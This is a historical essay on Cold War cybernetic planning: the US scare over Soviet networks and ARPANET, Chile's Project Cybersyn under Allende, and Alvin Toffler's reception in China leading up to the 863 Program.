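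Gerovitch compares these reports with the state of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which the government had founded in 1963 to develop the idea of a computerised national planning system. Its staff worked in a few crowded rooms without a computer. In 1967 they got a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, which they had to install in a local high school. Their first "network" connected it to one better machine in Leningrad. The institute's building opened in the mid-1970s. Its economists had asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building, but the ministry refused: "You are getting nothing. If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

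### How an ambition became a capability

American analysts were reading publicity from Soviet cyberneticians who wanted funding. The cyberneticians described the network as a national commitment because they hoped to make it one, and readers in Washington could not easily see which ministries opposed it. The claim also became more definite with repetition. In 1961 Anatoly Kitov proposed "a single automated system of control of the national economy" in the first volume of *Cybernetics—in the Service of Communism*. In 1962 Schlesinger wrote that the Soviets "may have" such technology by 1970. By 1964 the CIA was reporting that architects were at work on it.

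The mistake was easier to make after the Sputnik satellite of 1957 taught Americans not to dismiss Soviet technical boasts. Kurek still makes it in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, writing that a national network "was formed" to share economic data in real time.

Americans and Soviets each used the other country's efforts to argue for their own. Ford complained that the United States had no programme to match the Soviet one. The analysts noted in the 1966 report that American foundations had received many proposals for an institute to model whole societies but the United States still had none, while Leningrad had just opened an institute for social research. Soviet educators came home from a 1961 UNESCO meeting convinced that their country urgently needed teaching machines, and their lobbying led to an official research programme. Soviet leaders later reconsidered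 Glushkov's network when they heard about ARPANET.

The alarm spread well beyond the White House. RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force, published *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* (Levien and Maron, 1964), a primer for non-scientists intended partly for government officials and the military. In 1967 the commander of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division warned of a system "imposed upon us" from a command centre in Moscow. But no large American programme of cybernetic planning followed. The panel had found no reason for one, and the government did not try to copy a Soviet system that hardly existed.

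### Did the scare help to create the Internet?

Gerovitch argues that the scare had an important indirect effect. In his view, it drew American science administrators' attention to how people and computers work together, but also made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. Americans therefore built a modest version of the cybernetic vision under other names, and it grew into the Internet.

His argument rests mainly on J. C. R. Licklider, the MIT psychologist who became the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) at ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Licklider had attended Wiener's weekly discussion circle in the 1940s. He had worked closely with Miller and Rosenblith, who both joined the White House panel, and he was a friend of Wiesner, who put him in charge of a separate panel on scientific communication. For a time he divided his week between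 ARPA and Wiesner's office. In 1963 the IPTO began funding AI research generously. "It was heaven", Marvin Minsky of MIT recalled. Under a later director, the IPTO created ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and later became the Internet.

These connections make it very likely that Licklider knew about the scare, but they do not show that it changed what he did, and the dates suggest it did not. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found that the Pentagon had given ARPA the job of improving military command and control in June 1961, four months before the Party Congress. The study that led to the IPTO was finished that November. Licklider had already sketched a set of "thinking centers" in 1957, each with a large computer shared by several people and linked to the others by telecommunication lines. He modelled it on SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system,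 and published a version in 1960.

Licklider took over the IPTO in October 1962, the month of Schlesinger's memo, but he spent his first budget on the plans he already had. Of the first nine organisations he funded, eight were working on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*, he put off connecting the computers because time-sharing would take all his resources. He described the network to his researchers in *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (April 1963), where he still called his office ARPA's "Command & Control Research office". In Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), recorded in 1988, he recalled coming across a separate set of network designs, probably in an Air Force study group. They were by Paul Baran, a RAND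 engineer who wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack.

Simon's story also counts against Gerovitch on funding. The panel declined to exaggerate the Soviet threat, yet an agency with its own reasons to pay funded AI researchers that same year. Fear of the Soviet Union certainly helped to produce the Internet, but it was fear of things the Soviets had built. ARPA began in the panic over Sputnik, as Roy Rosenzweig notes in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers*, and SAGE existed to detect Soviet bombers. Without the cybernetics scare, Licklider would probably have had the same office, the same ideas and much the same budget.

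The claim that the scare discredited the word "cybernetics" has more support, but not much. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cybernetician, remembered that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could". But the CIA was promoting the field at the time. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), fear of a gap led the agency to create the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. Kline himself says cybernetics declined because its founders died and younger researchers preferred artificial intelligence. Another review of his book, on the site Technology and Society, adds that by 1964 many people thought the term overused. Researchers therefore had good reasons to drop the word that were unrelated to the Soviet scare.

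## Project Cybersyn in Chile

On 13 July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the Chilean government, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant he had never met, to ask for advice. Flores said he could now apply scientific management to an entire country, a scale "at which cybernetic thinking becomes a necessity". Beer replied that he would give up any of his consulting contracts to take part, "because I believe your country is really going to do it".

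Flores was general technical manager of CORFO, the state development corporation, which suddenly had to run a large part of Chilean industry. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had become president in November 1970, promising to nationalise the main industries while respecting elections and the law. By the end of 1971, the state controlled all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, according to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina 2006). A later essay by Eden Medina gives a total of more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. Medina, a historian of technology, interviewed many of the participants and worked through Beer's papers, and most later accounts depend on her research.

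CORFO often could not choose which firms it took over. Workers were occupying factories to force the government to nationalise them, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in Allende's first year had been on CORFO's list. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) describes a strike at the Yarur textile mill on the eve of May Day 1971, in which workers demanded nationalisation against the ministries' plans. The state appointed a manager, called an interventor, to each firm. Allende's coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, so some interventors were unqualified and a few were corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to obey a manager from a rival party.

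Beer had read Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, while working in the British steel industry, and made a career of applying its ideas to management. In 1962 his consulting firm sent a team to advise Chile's steel industry. Flores encountered cybernetics as a student, when he worked for the team and read Beer's books. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had worked with leading American cyberneticians, but he and his colleague Francisco Varela gave Flores's group only a few unofficial lectures.

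Beer also brought a vision of future government. In a 1971 essay he proposed a "Liberty Machine", a set of operations rooms where officials would see current information about the country and act on it at once, without going through a bureaucracy. He arrived in Santiago that November, on a fee of $500 a day, and explained his plans to Allende on the 12th. By Beer's account, which his interpreter later confirmed, the president asked for a system that was "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the top of his diagram, the place he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

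Flores could pay for his project out of CORFO's budget, so unlike Glushkov, he did not have to win over a finance minister. "I didn't need to convince people," he told Medina, adding that the cost was very small compared with the sums CORFO handled.

### The viable system model

The team worked from Beer's viable system model, set out in *Brain of the Firm*, which he brought to Santiago in manuscript. He based the model on the human nervous system, in which people consciously decide where to walk while lower parts of the system control their heart rate. Beer believed every organisation able to survive divides its work in a similar way.

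His reason was partly arithmetical. Cyberneticians call the number of states a system can be in its variety, and the British cybernetician Ross Ashby had argued that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. A hypothetical cotton mill might have three plants, for spinning, weaving and dyeing. If each plant reports five figures a day, and each figure is either normal or abnormal, the mill can be in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different states. No director can have a response ready for each one. A single plant has only 2⁵, or 32, states, and its foremen recognize most of them. The director should therefore let the plants handle their own problems and hear only about those they cannot solve.

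Beer's model has five levels, which he called systems.

- **System 1** is the three plants. They do the work and generate the daily figures, such as yarn spun, cotton used and workers absent. Each plant runs itself, within limits that keep the whole mill stable.
- **System 2** carries the figures between the plants and up to management. If spinning has a bad day, the weavers learn that yarn will run short and can switch some looms to another order. Beer compared this level to the spinal cord.
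- **System 3** is the director of operations, who sees all three plants at once. He can send a mechanic from dyeing to weaving, which neither plant could arrange alone.
- **System 4** is a development office that thinks about the future, such as whether to buy new looms. It also steps in when the director of operations has failed to cure a serious problem within a set time.
- **System 5** is the interventor, who decides the mill's general direction and how much it should produce.

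The pattern repeats at every scale. The mill is one unit in the textile sector, the sector is one unit in CORFO's industries, and those industries are part of the nation. In theory, Flores's team could use the same design on a factory floor and in the presidential palace.

The model suited Allende, who wanted factories to have freedom and the state to have the final say. A factory's freedom depended on how long it had to fix a problem before Santiago was alerted. A mill given two weeks to repair its looms would be nearly independent, while one given two hours would have little independence. Engineers from the capital set these limits, a task Beer called "designing freedom".

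The mill also fits the model more neatly than any Chilean enterprise did. Medina points out that the five levels did not describe how the state enterprises worked, and that hardly any had a System 4. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that the team had trouble applying the model. They could not tell from the book whether quality control in a factory belonged to System 1, 3 or 4, or whether a finance department could count as an operating unit.

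### The four parts and how far they got

Beer's team named the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and Synco in Spanish. They hoped to finish in October 1972.

**Cybernet** was a network of telex machines, typewriters that send text to one another over long distances. The state computer company, ECOM, could spare time on only one mainframe computer, so Beer proposed connecting the factories to it by telex. The national telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. These machines were useful because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was quietly cutting off its credit. Engineers sometimes won over factory managers by promising them a free telex. By September 1973 Cybernet was working, and it was the only part of Cybersyn the government used regularly.

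The Cyberstride software checked production figures for unusual values. Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its operations and chose about five figures for it to send in daily. The program used a forecasting method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971 to distinguish temporary fluctuations from the start of a lasting change. The method assigns probabilities to several explanations and updates them as new figures arrive.

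Suppose the weaving plant in the invented mill normally makes 100 rolls of cloth a day, give or take 5, and on Monday it makes 85. Past experience suggests that nine in ten such drops are over by the next day. On Tuesday the plant makes 87, which is about twenty times more likely if output has settled at a lower level than if the trouble has passed. The odds therefore move from nine to one against a lasting problem to about two to one in favour. Output of 86 on Wednesday raises them to roughly ninety to one. Cyberstride compared more explanations than these two, including the start of a steady or accelerating trend.

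Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version of the software while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The first printout came on 21 March 1972, and Beer telexed a colleague, "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." In May 1973 Allende told Congress that the system included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, and that these earned half of the sector's revenue. The government's figure counted every firm connected "to some degree".

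CHECO, short for Chilean Economy, was a computer simulation for trying out economic policies before adopting them. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, did most of the work with software from MIT, and a Chilean group checked his calculations. When they tested the model on national statistics, it gave poor results, and the team blamed the age of the statistics. CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

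The operations room is the part of Project Cybersyn that people remember. Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer, and his Chilean colleagues built a hexagonal room in Santagio with seven fibreglass chairs in a circle. They chose seven because an odd number prevents tied votes, and because the psychologist George Miller, who had sat on Kennedy's cybernetics panel, had written that people can handle about seven channels of information at once. Buttons on the armrests changed the pictures on the screens. The screens were simulated, with slide projectors behind the wall showing charts that graphic designers had drawn by hand. Warnings appeared on strips of acrylic tape that an attendant stuck on from the back.

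Allende visited the operations room at the end of December 1972, when the heat made the electronics malfunction. "You would push for one thing and something else would appear," one of the designers told Medina. Allende told the team to keep going. On 8 September 1973 he asked for the room to be moved to his palace, but it was still a prototype three days later, when the armed forces overthrew him.

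### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest the government's plans for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and some strikers blocked the roads. The strikers received substantial funding from the United States. Chile is more than 4,000 kilometres long, and its factories and shops depended on trucks.

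Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for sectors such as transport, energy and food, and connected them by telex. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) describes how officials used the messages to find out which roads were open, where the fuel was and which trucks they could still send. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. On 6 November, four days after the strike ended, Herman Schwember of the Cybersyn team wrote to Beer that "the growth of our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination". Allende soon made Flores minister of the economy.

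The best-known claim about the strike is that the telex network let the government keep supplies moving with 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 on strike. It comes from a 2003 interview that Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO in 1972, gave Medina. Silva was in a position to know, but he was recalling events from three decades earlier. The strike ended in a political bargain, in which Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet. Some later writers go further than Silva and wrongly say that Cybersyn broke the strike.

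In *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026), the economist Sebastian Edwards tested the effect on production using monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors and a model of how much each should have suffered from the loss of trucks. Industrial output fell by about 9 per cent overall, but the four sectors the government had prioritised did better than the model predicted, by 17 index points on average. When Edwards assigned the priority label to sectors at random, about one assignment in ten produced a lead over the other sectors at least as large. This is weak evidence that the lead was not luck, because economists usually look for one in twenty or fewer.

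Even if the lead is real, the telex may not have caused it. The sectors that held up best were mainly state-owned, with simple supply chains and army help in moving goods, and any of these could have protected them without the telex. In food and drink, where supplies were hardest to coordinate, priority status made no measurable difference.

Cybersyn's cybernetics contributed little to any of this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose notes in *Project Cybersyn* (2022) follow Medina's book closely, observes that officials seem not to have used Cyberstride and that the operations room was unfinished. He thinks telegrams would have worked as well. Medina gives the project more credit because messages went straight to people with the power to act on them, much as Beer had recommended. The two accounts are compatible, since without Cybersyn the telex machines might well have stayed in storage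 and the government would have managed with telephones and telegrams, probably somewhat less well.

The network gave the government time. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials went back to the telex, but it could not protect drivers from attack. About twenty people had died by the middle of the month.

Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the first strike. As minister, Flores faced inflation, a black market and the threat of a coup, and he decided that technology could do little about them. Beer concluded that his own plans had been too modest. He wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption, and had already proposed meters in people's homes so that viewers could signal pleasure or displeasure during political broadcasts. By February 1973 he was writing that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed".

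### Late figures, absent workers and the press

Beer's early reports promised control in real time, but the computer was too slow. Delays on the first mainframe exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Staff also had to keep reminding managers to send their figures. Espejo remembers the data as a few days old, which the team called "almost real time".

In the cotton mill, Cyberstride needed Wednesday's figure to be nearly sure that the looms had broken down on Monday. With a two-day delay, the warning would reach the manager on Friday, when he had already seen the looms idle all week. He therefore had little reason to send his figures promptly, which made the next warning even later. An official in Santiago, however, would first learn of the breakdown from the warning. Delay thus made the system more useful to the centre than to the factory, the reverse of what Beer intended.

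The centre also received warnings early. In Beer's design, an alert went only to the interventor until a time limit expired. Isaquino Benadof, who ran the programming at ECOM, told Medina that his office sent its results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. According to her book, as quoted by Shalizi, the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo at the same time. In both accounts, the staff did not observe the time limit, which was supposed to guarantee the factory's freedom.

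The government had been waiting six months for economic statistics, so figures a few days old were still a great improvement. After the October strike, CORFO sent the palace a daily report with charts of production, transport and trouble spots until September 1973.

Workers had little part in Cybersyn. Beer said that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the man who worked in it, and he chose large buttons over a keyboard partly so that workers' committees could use the operations room. The engineers were told to build their models with workers, but they often talked down to them, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. Most workers never heard of Cybersyn. At MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, employees did use the production figures as a basis for bonuses. But its interventor was also the director of ECOM, and the factory dropped the project when he left.

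Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the team, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was "really motivated by the central concept". Managers accepted the work because it gave them "a more effective traditional management". He called the result "not even a halfway revolution".

Meanwhile, journalists mistook a plan for an existing capability, as the CIA's analysts had a decade earlier. On 7 January 1973 the *Observer* in London announced "Chile Run by Computer" and reported that the government had secretly switched on the first system to control an entire economy. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* followed with "Popular Unity Controls Us by Computer", and *Ercilla* presented the project as Mr Beer's Big Brother. The American computer specialist Herb Grosch was the one expert who loudly disbelieved them, writing to *New Scientist* that it was a good thing the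 scheme was "only a bad dream".

The fear behind the headlines was more reasonable than the reporting. Cyberstride measured "social unease" by the share of workers absent. The head of the armed forces asked about military uses for the operations room, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems. Beer warned in April 1973 that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if others took them without the reorganisation he wanted. After the coup, military officers questioned members of the team, failed to understand the system and lost interest. One officer stabbed the slides with a knife. By 1975 the military government had chosen to sell most of the nationalised firms, and it had no use for a system to manage them.

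### A lost alternative, or a failure in progress?

In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), her book on the project, Medina argues that politics and technology shaped each other. Politics created possibilities for the project, since no other government was offering Beer a national economy to work on, and later removed them regardless of the system's merits. The record supports her on many details. The credit squeeze pushed the team towards second-hand telexes, and Allende's demands persuaded Beer that he needed more than a set of tools for managers. Technology had less effect on politics. Cybersyn gave Flores a career and Beer a larger theory of revolution, but Allende had decided on nationalisation before anyone wrote to Beer, and he did not change course because of the computer's output.

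Admirers see in Cybersyn a lost alternative to both the market and the Soviet plan. *Transitional programme*, a review in Radical Philosophy, calls it "a study in re-imagining what democratic planning might be". New Statesman's *New Times* credits Allende's government with a technology that anticipated the internet and big data. *Operative communication* (Vehlken 2022) lists similar headlines, including "The Socialist Internet". These accounts tend to describe the design as if it had been put into operation. *New Times* puts two mainframes in the control room, which contained slide projectors, and Red Pepper describes "a daily exchange of information between workers and their government", though most workers did not know that the system existed.

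Cybersyn's admirers have a stronger case when they defend the idea itself. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), Cybersyn matters as a feedback system in which many places collect data, only serious problems are passed upwards, and people make the decisions. This is a real alternative to Glushkov's OGAS, which was meant to recalculate the plan for a whole economy. But Cybersyn's design does not determine who benefits. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in a podcast series reviewed in *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023), found a similar architecture in Operation Condor, the joint campaign of South American dictatorships against their opponents.

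Critics think the project was already failing on its own and that the coup hid this. Jacobin calls it "a masterful branding effort". Shalizi is kinder about the people but equally critical of the system. He considers Cyberstride a complete flop as an early-warning system and denies that it was planning, because when it reported a shortage, managers and officials still had to find the missing supplies themselves. Had Allende survived and the team finished, he expects they would have had what companies now call a dashboard, a screen of indicators with alerts. He also notes that nobody seems to have worried about false figures, although a manager protecting an easy target had the same reasons to distort them as the Soviet factory director who hid steel.

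Beer's verdict is the strongest evidence for the critics, because he gave it five months before the coup. *On Decybernation* (2023), a blog post, reproduces passages from his unpublished report of April 1973. He wrote that if the aim was to meet the project's technical objectives, "then we have succeeded", but if it was a new system of government, "it seems that we are not going to get it". Colleagues had rejected his proposals for reorganising the state as politically unrealistic, and he expected to end up with "an old system of government with some new tools". But he was judging by an extreme standard, and a government can gain a good deal from new tools.

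The surviving papers and interviews show what each part of Cybersyn did before September 1973. They don't show whether faster computers and a few quiet years would have brought its warnings in on time, or whether the team's planned training courses would have drawn workers in. Allende's government did not get those years, and it might have fallen even without the coup.

The software had one later trial, in Uruguay. In exile in Britain, Espejo and his students rewrote Cyberstride for microcomputers under the name Cyberfilter, and in the 1980s a team in Uruguay adapted it for the office of President Julio María Sanguinetti to track the country's economic indicators. Computers were by then fast enough for the statistics to work without the earlier delays. The president supported the project, and Espejo believes that it influenced decisions. But when Espejo read the Uruguayan team's history of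 the project, he found no results from the viable system model and no shift of power towards employees. Beer had lost interest as the work turned into an information system for executives. Espejo's business clients in Europe, including a division of the chemical company Hoechst, were more curious about the model, and wanted help with their organisation more than they wanted the software. No government has yet combined the working software with the model.

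## Alvin Toffler and technology policy in China

Alvin Toffler paid a short visit to China in January 1983, but most Chinese officials knew him only through a translation of his book *The Third Wave*. Unlike Stafford Beer, who went to Santiago and helped build a system for the Chilean government, he never worked for the Chinese government. Even so, Julian Gewirtz (2019) argues in *The Futurists of Beijing* that Toffler's ideas shaped the 863 Program, through which the Chinese state funded advanced technology research from 1986 to 2016. Gewirtz presents strong documentary evidence that the premier, Zhao Ziyang, directed the creation of the programme and that official histories later left Zhao out. His claim that the programme grew out of Zhao's response to Toffler is much harder to establish.

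### The appeal of skipping a stage

Toffler wrote with his wife Heidi, and their book *Future Shock* (1970) had more than five million copies in print. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler argued that a third wave of change, after farming and then industry, was already remaking schools, families and companies. He thought rich countries would have to rethink even the market and create a "twenty-first century democracy". He called China "the world's biggest First Wave nation".

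Chinese leaders often remarked that their country had missed the Industrial Revolution. If every country has to pass through Toffler's waves in order, a poor country must spend decades building steel mills while richer ones move on to computers, and it will still be behind at the end. China's lack of industry would matter much less if Toffler was right that there was another route.

The government had also just failed in an attempt to industrialise quickly by importing factories. In July 1977 planners proposed to import $6.5 billion worth over eight years, and by the following summer they had raised the figure to $80 billion. China ended 1978 with $167 million in foreign reserves, as the economist Barry Naughton (2021) notes in *Bringing the Economy to Life*. The planners had meant to pay with oil, but the petroleum ministry found that it could not increase exports, and the programme collapsed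 within months.

Older officials had reason to distrust talk of leaps. In the Great Leap Forward of 1958, Mao Zedong had tried to industrialise the country in a few years by mass effort, and millions starved. Zhao's version was more cautious. He spoke of the next ten to twenty years and expected experts to do the work. He also kept technology apart from politics, whereas Mao had written that the two must be unified.

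China had just skipped a stage in television. In 1978 the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping, wanted a communications satellite because a good teacher could reach only 10,000 people in the Great Hall of the People but the whole country by satellite. According to *A Place for One's Mat*, a history of the Chinese space programme by Kulacki and Lewis (2009), talks to buy an American satellite broke down, and Chinese engineers spent years on a difficult liquid-hydrogen rocket engine, which failed on its first launch in January 1984. The second launch succeeded, and on 18 April the Party secretary of Xinjiang, in the far west, reported that people there could watch the national news live for the first time. The rocket engineers had not skipped a stage, since they were building on more than two decades of work on missiles. Toffler had no part in the satellite project, because the leadership had approved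 it in 1975.

### How the book reached the premier

Dong Leshan, a translator at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, travelled to the United States in the spring of 1981. Everyone he discussed American intellectual life with talked about Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave*. He summarised it that year in two articles for *Dushu*, a magazine that many of China's leading intellectuals read, and advised readers to understand Toffler's predictions even if they could not accept his theories. The Chinese Society for Futures Studies, whose members included engineers, economists and officials, then invited Toffler to lecture. Toffler was so eager to go that he offered to pay his own way, and he asked to meet the people responsible for long-term planning.

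Toffler spoke at the Academy on 2 January 1983. Hu Qiaomu, a conservative official who thought Toffler dismissive of socialism, reportedly tried to keep the audience small. In Shanghai he met the mayor, Wang Daohan. Toffler recalled that his hosts kept asking whether China had to go through "the traditional industrial revolution in order to feed our people". Two months later a Beijing publisher printed 3,000 copies of a translation for "internal" circulation, which kept it out of ordinary bookshops. The translators removed critical references to Marx but kept the chapter on democracy.

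Three thousand copies were enough because the readers were few and well connected. *China's Technocratic Movement and the World Economic Herald* (Li and White, 1991) describes a Shanghai weekly that campaigned for Toffler's third wave. Its honorary chairman was Wang Daohan, and its directors and advisers included Huan Xiang, a diplomat who advised Zhao, and Ma Hong, the president of the Academy. Li and White also explain that the idea benefited engineers. In the first six years of the 1980s, the government retired more than 1.37 million senior officials and promoted more than 469,000 younger graduates, mostly engineers, to posts above the county level. A theory in which technology changes every society, capitalist or socialist, gave engineers a good claim to govern. Soviet scientists had found cybernetics useful for a similar reason.

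Huan wrote the report that caught Zhao's attention. He divided industries into those that depend mainly on labour, on capital and on knowledge, which roughly match Toffler's waves, and argued that China could use the current changes to reach its long-term goals. In his speech of 9 October 1983, Zhao cited Toffler, Japanese reporting on technology and *Megatrends* (1982), an American bestseller in which John Naisbitt described a shift from industrial society to an "information society" where information matters more than capital. Zhao thought the change would centre on computers and genetic engineering. He told the officials to look for places where China could skip "some of the stage of traditional industrial development". He attributed that idea to Toffler, but he could have learned about the technologies from any of these sources.

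### Ma Hong's study group and the propaganda attack

Zhao set up two study groups, one under Ma Hong at the State Council and one under Wang Daohan in Shanghai. On 12 October, three days after the speech, Deng backed a campaign against "spiritual pollution" from the West, though Gewirtz has found no evidence that the speech provoked it. Later that month, Ma told officials to be careful when reading *The Third Wave*. He and his colleagues then held a conference for about 1,600 officials, experts and scientists, and a seminar for several dozen vice-ministers.

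On 14 February 1984 Party propagandists attacked Toffler's *The Third Wave* in one of their own bulletins. They wrote that the third wave was "not a scientific concept" and had no place in Party policy. They had read Toffler accurately. He argued that technology drives history, so anyone who fully accepted his theory had little use for the Party's, in which workers overthrow capitalists. The propagandists excused Zhao, saying he had cited the book only for its "reference value". The authorities banned the book for a time. Ma, who had recommended it a few months before, told provincial officials that it opposed Marxism, and said he was troubled by a Peking University student who had called Marxism out of date and Toffler correct.

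Ma's group carried on despite the attack. Nine days later, the State Planning Commission included a short section on the New Technological Revolution, crediting Ma's work, in its draft of the next five-year plan. On 13 March the group presented ways for China to "jump" stages, and on 30 March the State Council approved its agenda. Some of the young officials involved imagined that by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, China might clone people and recreate the crowd that had heard Mao speak in Tiananmen Square in 1949. The authorities soon lifted the ban on Toffler's book and removed its "internal" label, and publishers printed as many as a million copies between 1983 and 1988. In a 1986 survey, 78.6 per cent of the college students who replied said they had read it.

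Toffler's phrase remained risky, but Zhao's became official in October 1984, when the Party's Central Committee gave "the emerging global New Technological Revolution" as one reason for its decision on economic reform, the most important of the decade. Zhao's phrase was probably safer because Soviet and East European theorists had written about a "scientific-technological revolution" for decades, so a Marxist could use it without accepting Toffler's view of history. In June 1985 Zhao merged three research centres into one that reported directly to the State Council, and put Ma in charge. The new centre continued the study group's work, but its staff wrote policy papers and had no laboratories to fund.

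### The four scientists and the 863 Program

In February 1986 Chen Fangyun, an expert on radio electronics, visited Wang Daheng, an optical scientist. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, they talked all night and agreed that China needed its own high-technology plan. They drafted a proposal with the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the space engineer Yang Jiachi. All four were veterans of the Mao-era weapons and satellite programmes. They argued that China should start at once with the people and money it had, because it would be too late if it waited ten or fifteen years until it was richer, and no foreigner would sell it the newest technology.

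Wang Daheng bypassed the ministries and gave the proposal to a former office mate who had married one of Deng Xiaoping's daughters. The accompanying letter was dated 3 March 1986. Deng approved the proposal in writing on 5 March and told Zhao Ziyang to consult experts and not to delay. The programme was named 863 after the year and month.

Zhao met the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, Song Jian, on 8 March and asked for a preliminary plan by August. On 22 March he told the officials in charge that the goals reached into the next century. He suggested bioengineering as a priority and wanted the work organised across disciplines, "horizontal, not vertical". Otherwise, he said, "we'll spend a lot of money and not produce major results". On 7 April he reminded a group of scientists that many of them had been in Ma's study group. He also said the new programme would be harder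 to run than the one for nuclear weapons and missiles, because everybody had known what to build then, while nobody could yet say which technologies would help the economy most.

Kulacki and Lewis write that about two hundred experts took part in the planning. On 25 September Zhao sent Deng a list of fifteen projects that 124 experts had drawn up. The projects fell into seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Deng approved the list on 6 October, the Politburo agreed, and the State Council authorised 10 billion yuan.

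The scientists were stunned by the programme's budget of about 10 billion yuan. When officials asked Wang Ganchang during the planning how much it would need, he suggested 10 million yuan, according to Kulacki and Lewis. Xinmin Weekly (2019) reports that he said, after a long silence, that 200 million a year would do. The final budget equalled about half of China's defence budget for 1986, but it was to be spread over about fifteen years, at some 670 million yuan a year, or about 3 per cent of defence spending at the 1986 rate. Nearly a third of the funding went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology.

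### The name missing from Deng's note

The full text of Deng's note of 5 March includes the instruction "Comrade Ziyang should take charge of this". Most Chinese accounts leave it out. Kankanews, for example, gives only Deng's order to decide quickly and not delay. Gewirtz traces the spread of the shortened version partly to a 1991 book from the official Military Science Publishing House, which mentions Toffler several times but never Zhao. By then Zhao had lost his posts for opposing martial law during the 1989 Tiananmen protests and was under house arrest, where he stayed until he died in 2005. Foreign scholars had little else to rely on, so they repeated the edited note and presented the programme as Deng's.

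Others had reported the fuller text before Gewirtz. Kulacki and Lewis wrote in 2009 that Deng addressed his note to Zhao, and Zhi and Pearson (2017), in *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy*, quote the note from a Chinese book published in 2012. But Gewirtz also used nearly 500 leaked documents related to Zhao, which came out in 2016. They show the premier working on the programme at almost every stage between Deng's two approvals.

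However, the documents mainly show who organised the programme. Deng had ordered Zhao to organise it, and a premier with no interest in futurism would have had to obey too.

### Would China have done it without Toffler?

The connection between Toffler and the 863 Program easily passes some of the four tests of influence. Zhao named *The Third Wave* in a dated speech more than two years before the programme, which establishes contact, and the programme received a budget and staff. The shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. Gewirtz notes that the four scientists opened their proposal with the New Technological Revolution, which he reads as a link to Zhao's earlier work. But by 1986 the phrase had appeared in a Central Committee decision and, during 1984, in more than a dozen *People's Daily* articles a month. Anyone asking the leadership for research money would have used it. In their short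 covering letter, where they gave their reasons most directly, the scientists cited America's "Star Wars Plan" and how other countries would react to it.

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against nuclear missiles, in March 1983. Kulacki and Lewis show that it started an argument among senior Chinese officials and experts that lasted almost three years. One side wanted a high-technology programme in response, while the other wanted modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. Neither side won, and the scientists went to Deng to get around the deadlock. This complicates Gewirtz's account, because Zhao had been promoting the New Technological Revolution since the autumn of 1983 and his own government had still not agreed on a programme like the 863.

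Other governments were also starting programmes without needing Toffler to persuade them. Seventeen West European countries set up the Eureka research programme, the Soviet Union and its allies drew up a joint plan for scientific progress, and Japan adopted a ten-year policy. Chinese officials had long measured themselves against such rivals. In MacroPolo's *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017), the political scientist Evan Feigenbaum describes a secret report on Japanese technology that circulated among China's leaders during the famine in 1961 and helped to persuade Mao to keep investing in advanced weapons. Deng later justified an expensive particle collider by saying that if China stayed out, "the gap will only become greater". He would probably have been receptive to the scientists' letter even if his premier had not read Toffler.

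Zhao was already interested in technology. Beijing Review (1982) reported that he had called scientific and technological progress the key to economic growth, some six weeks before Toffler arrived. The government had started a programme for key technologies that same year. People's Daily's *Revitalize Our Country's Electronics Industry* (1983), published a month before Zhao's speech, describes the electronics industry as already part of the current five-year plan.

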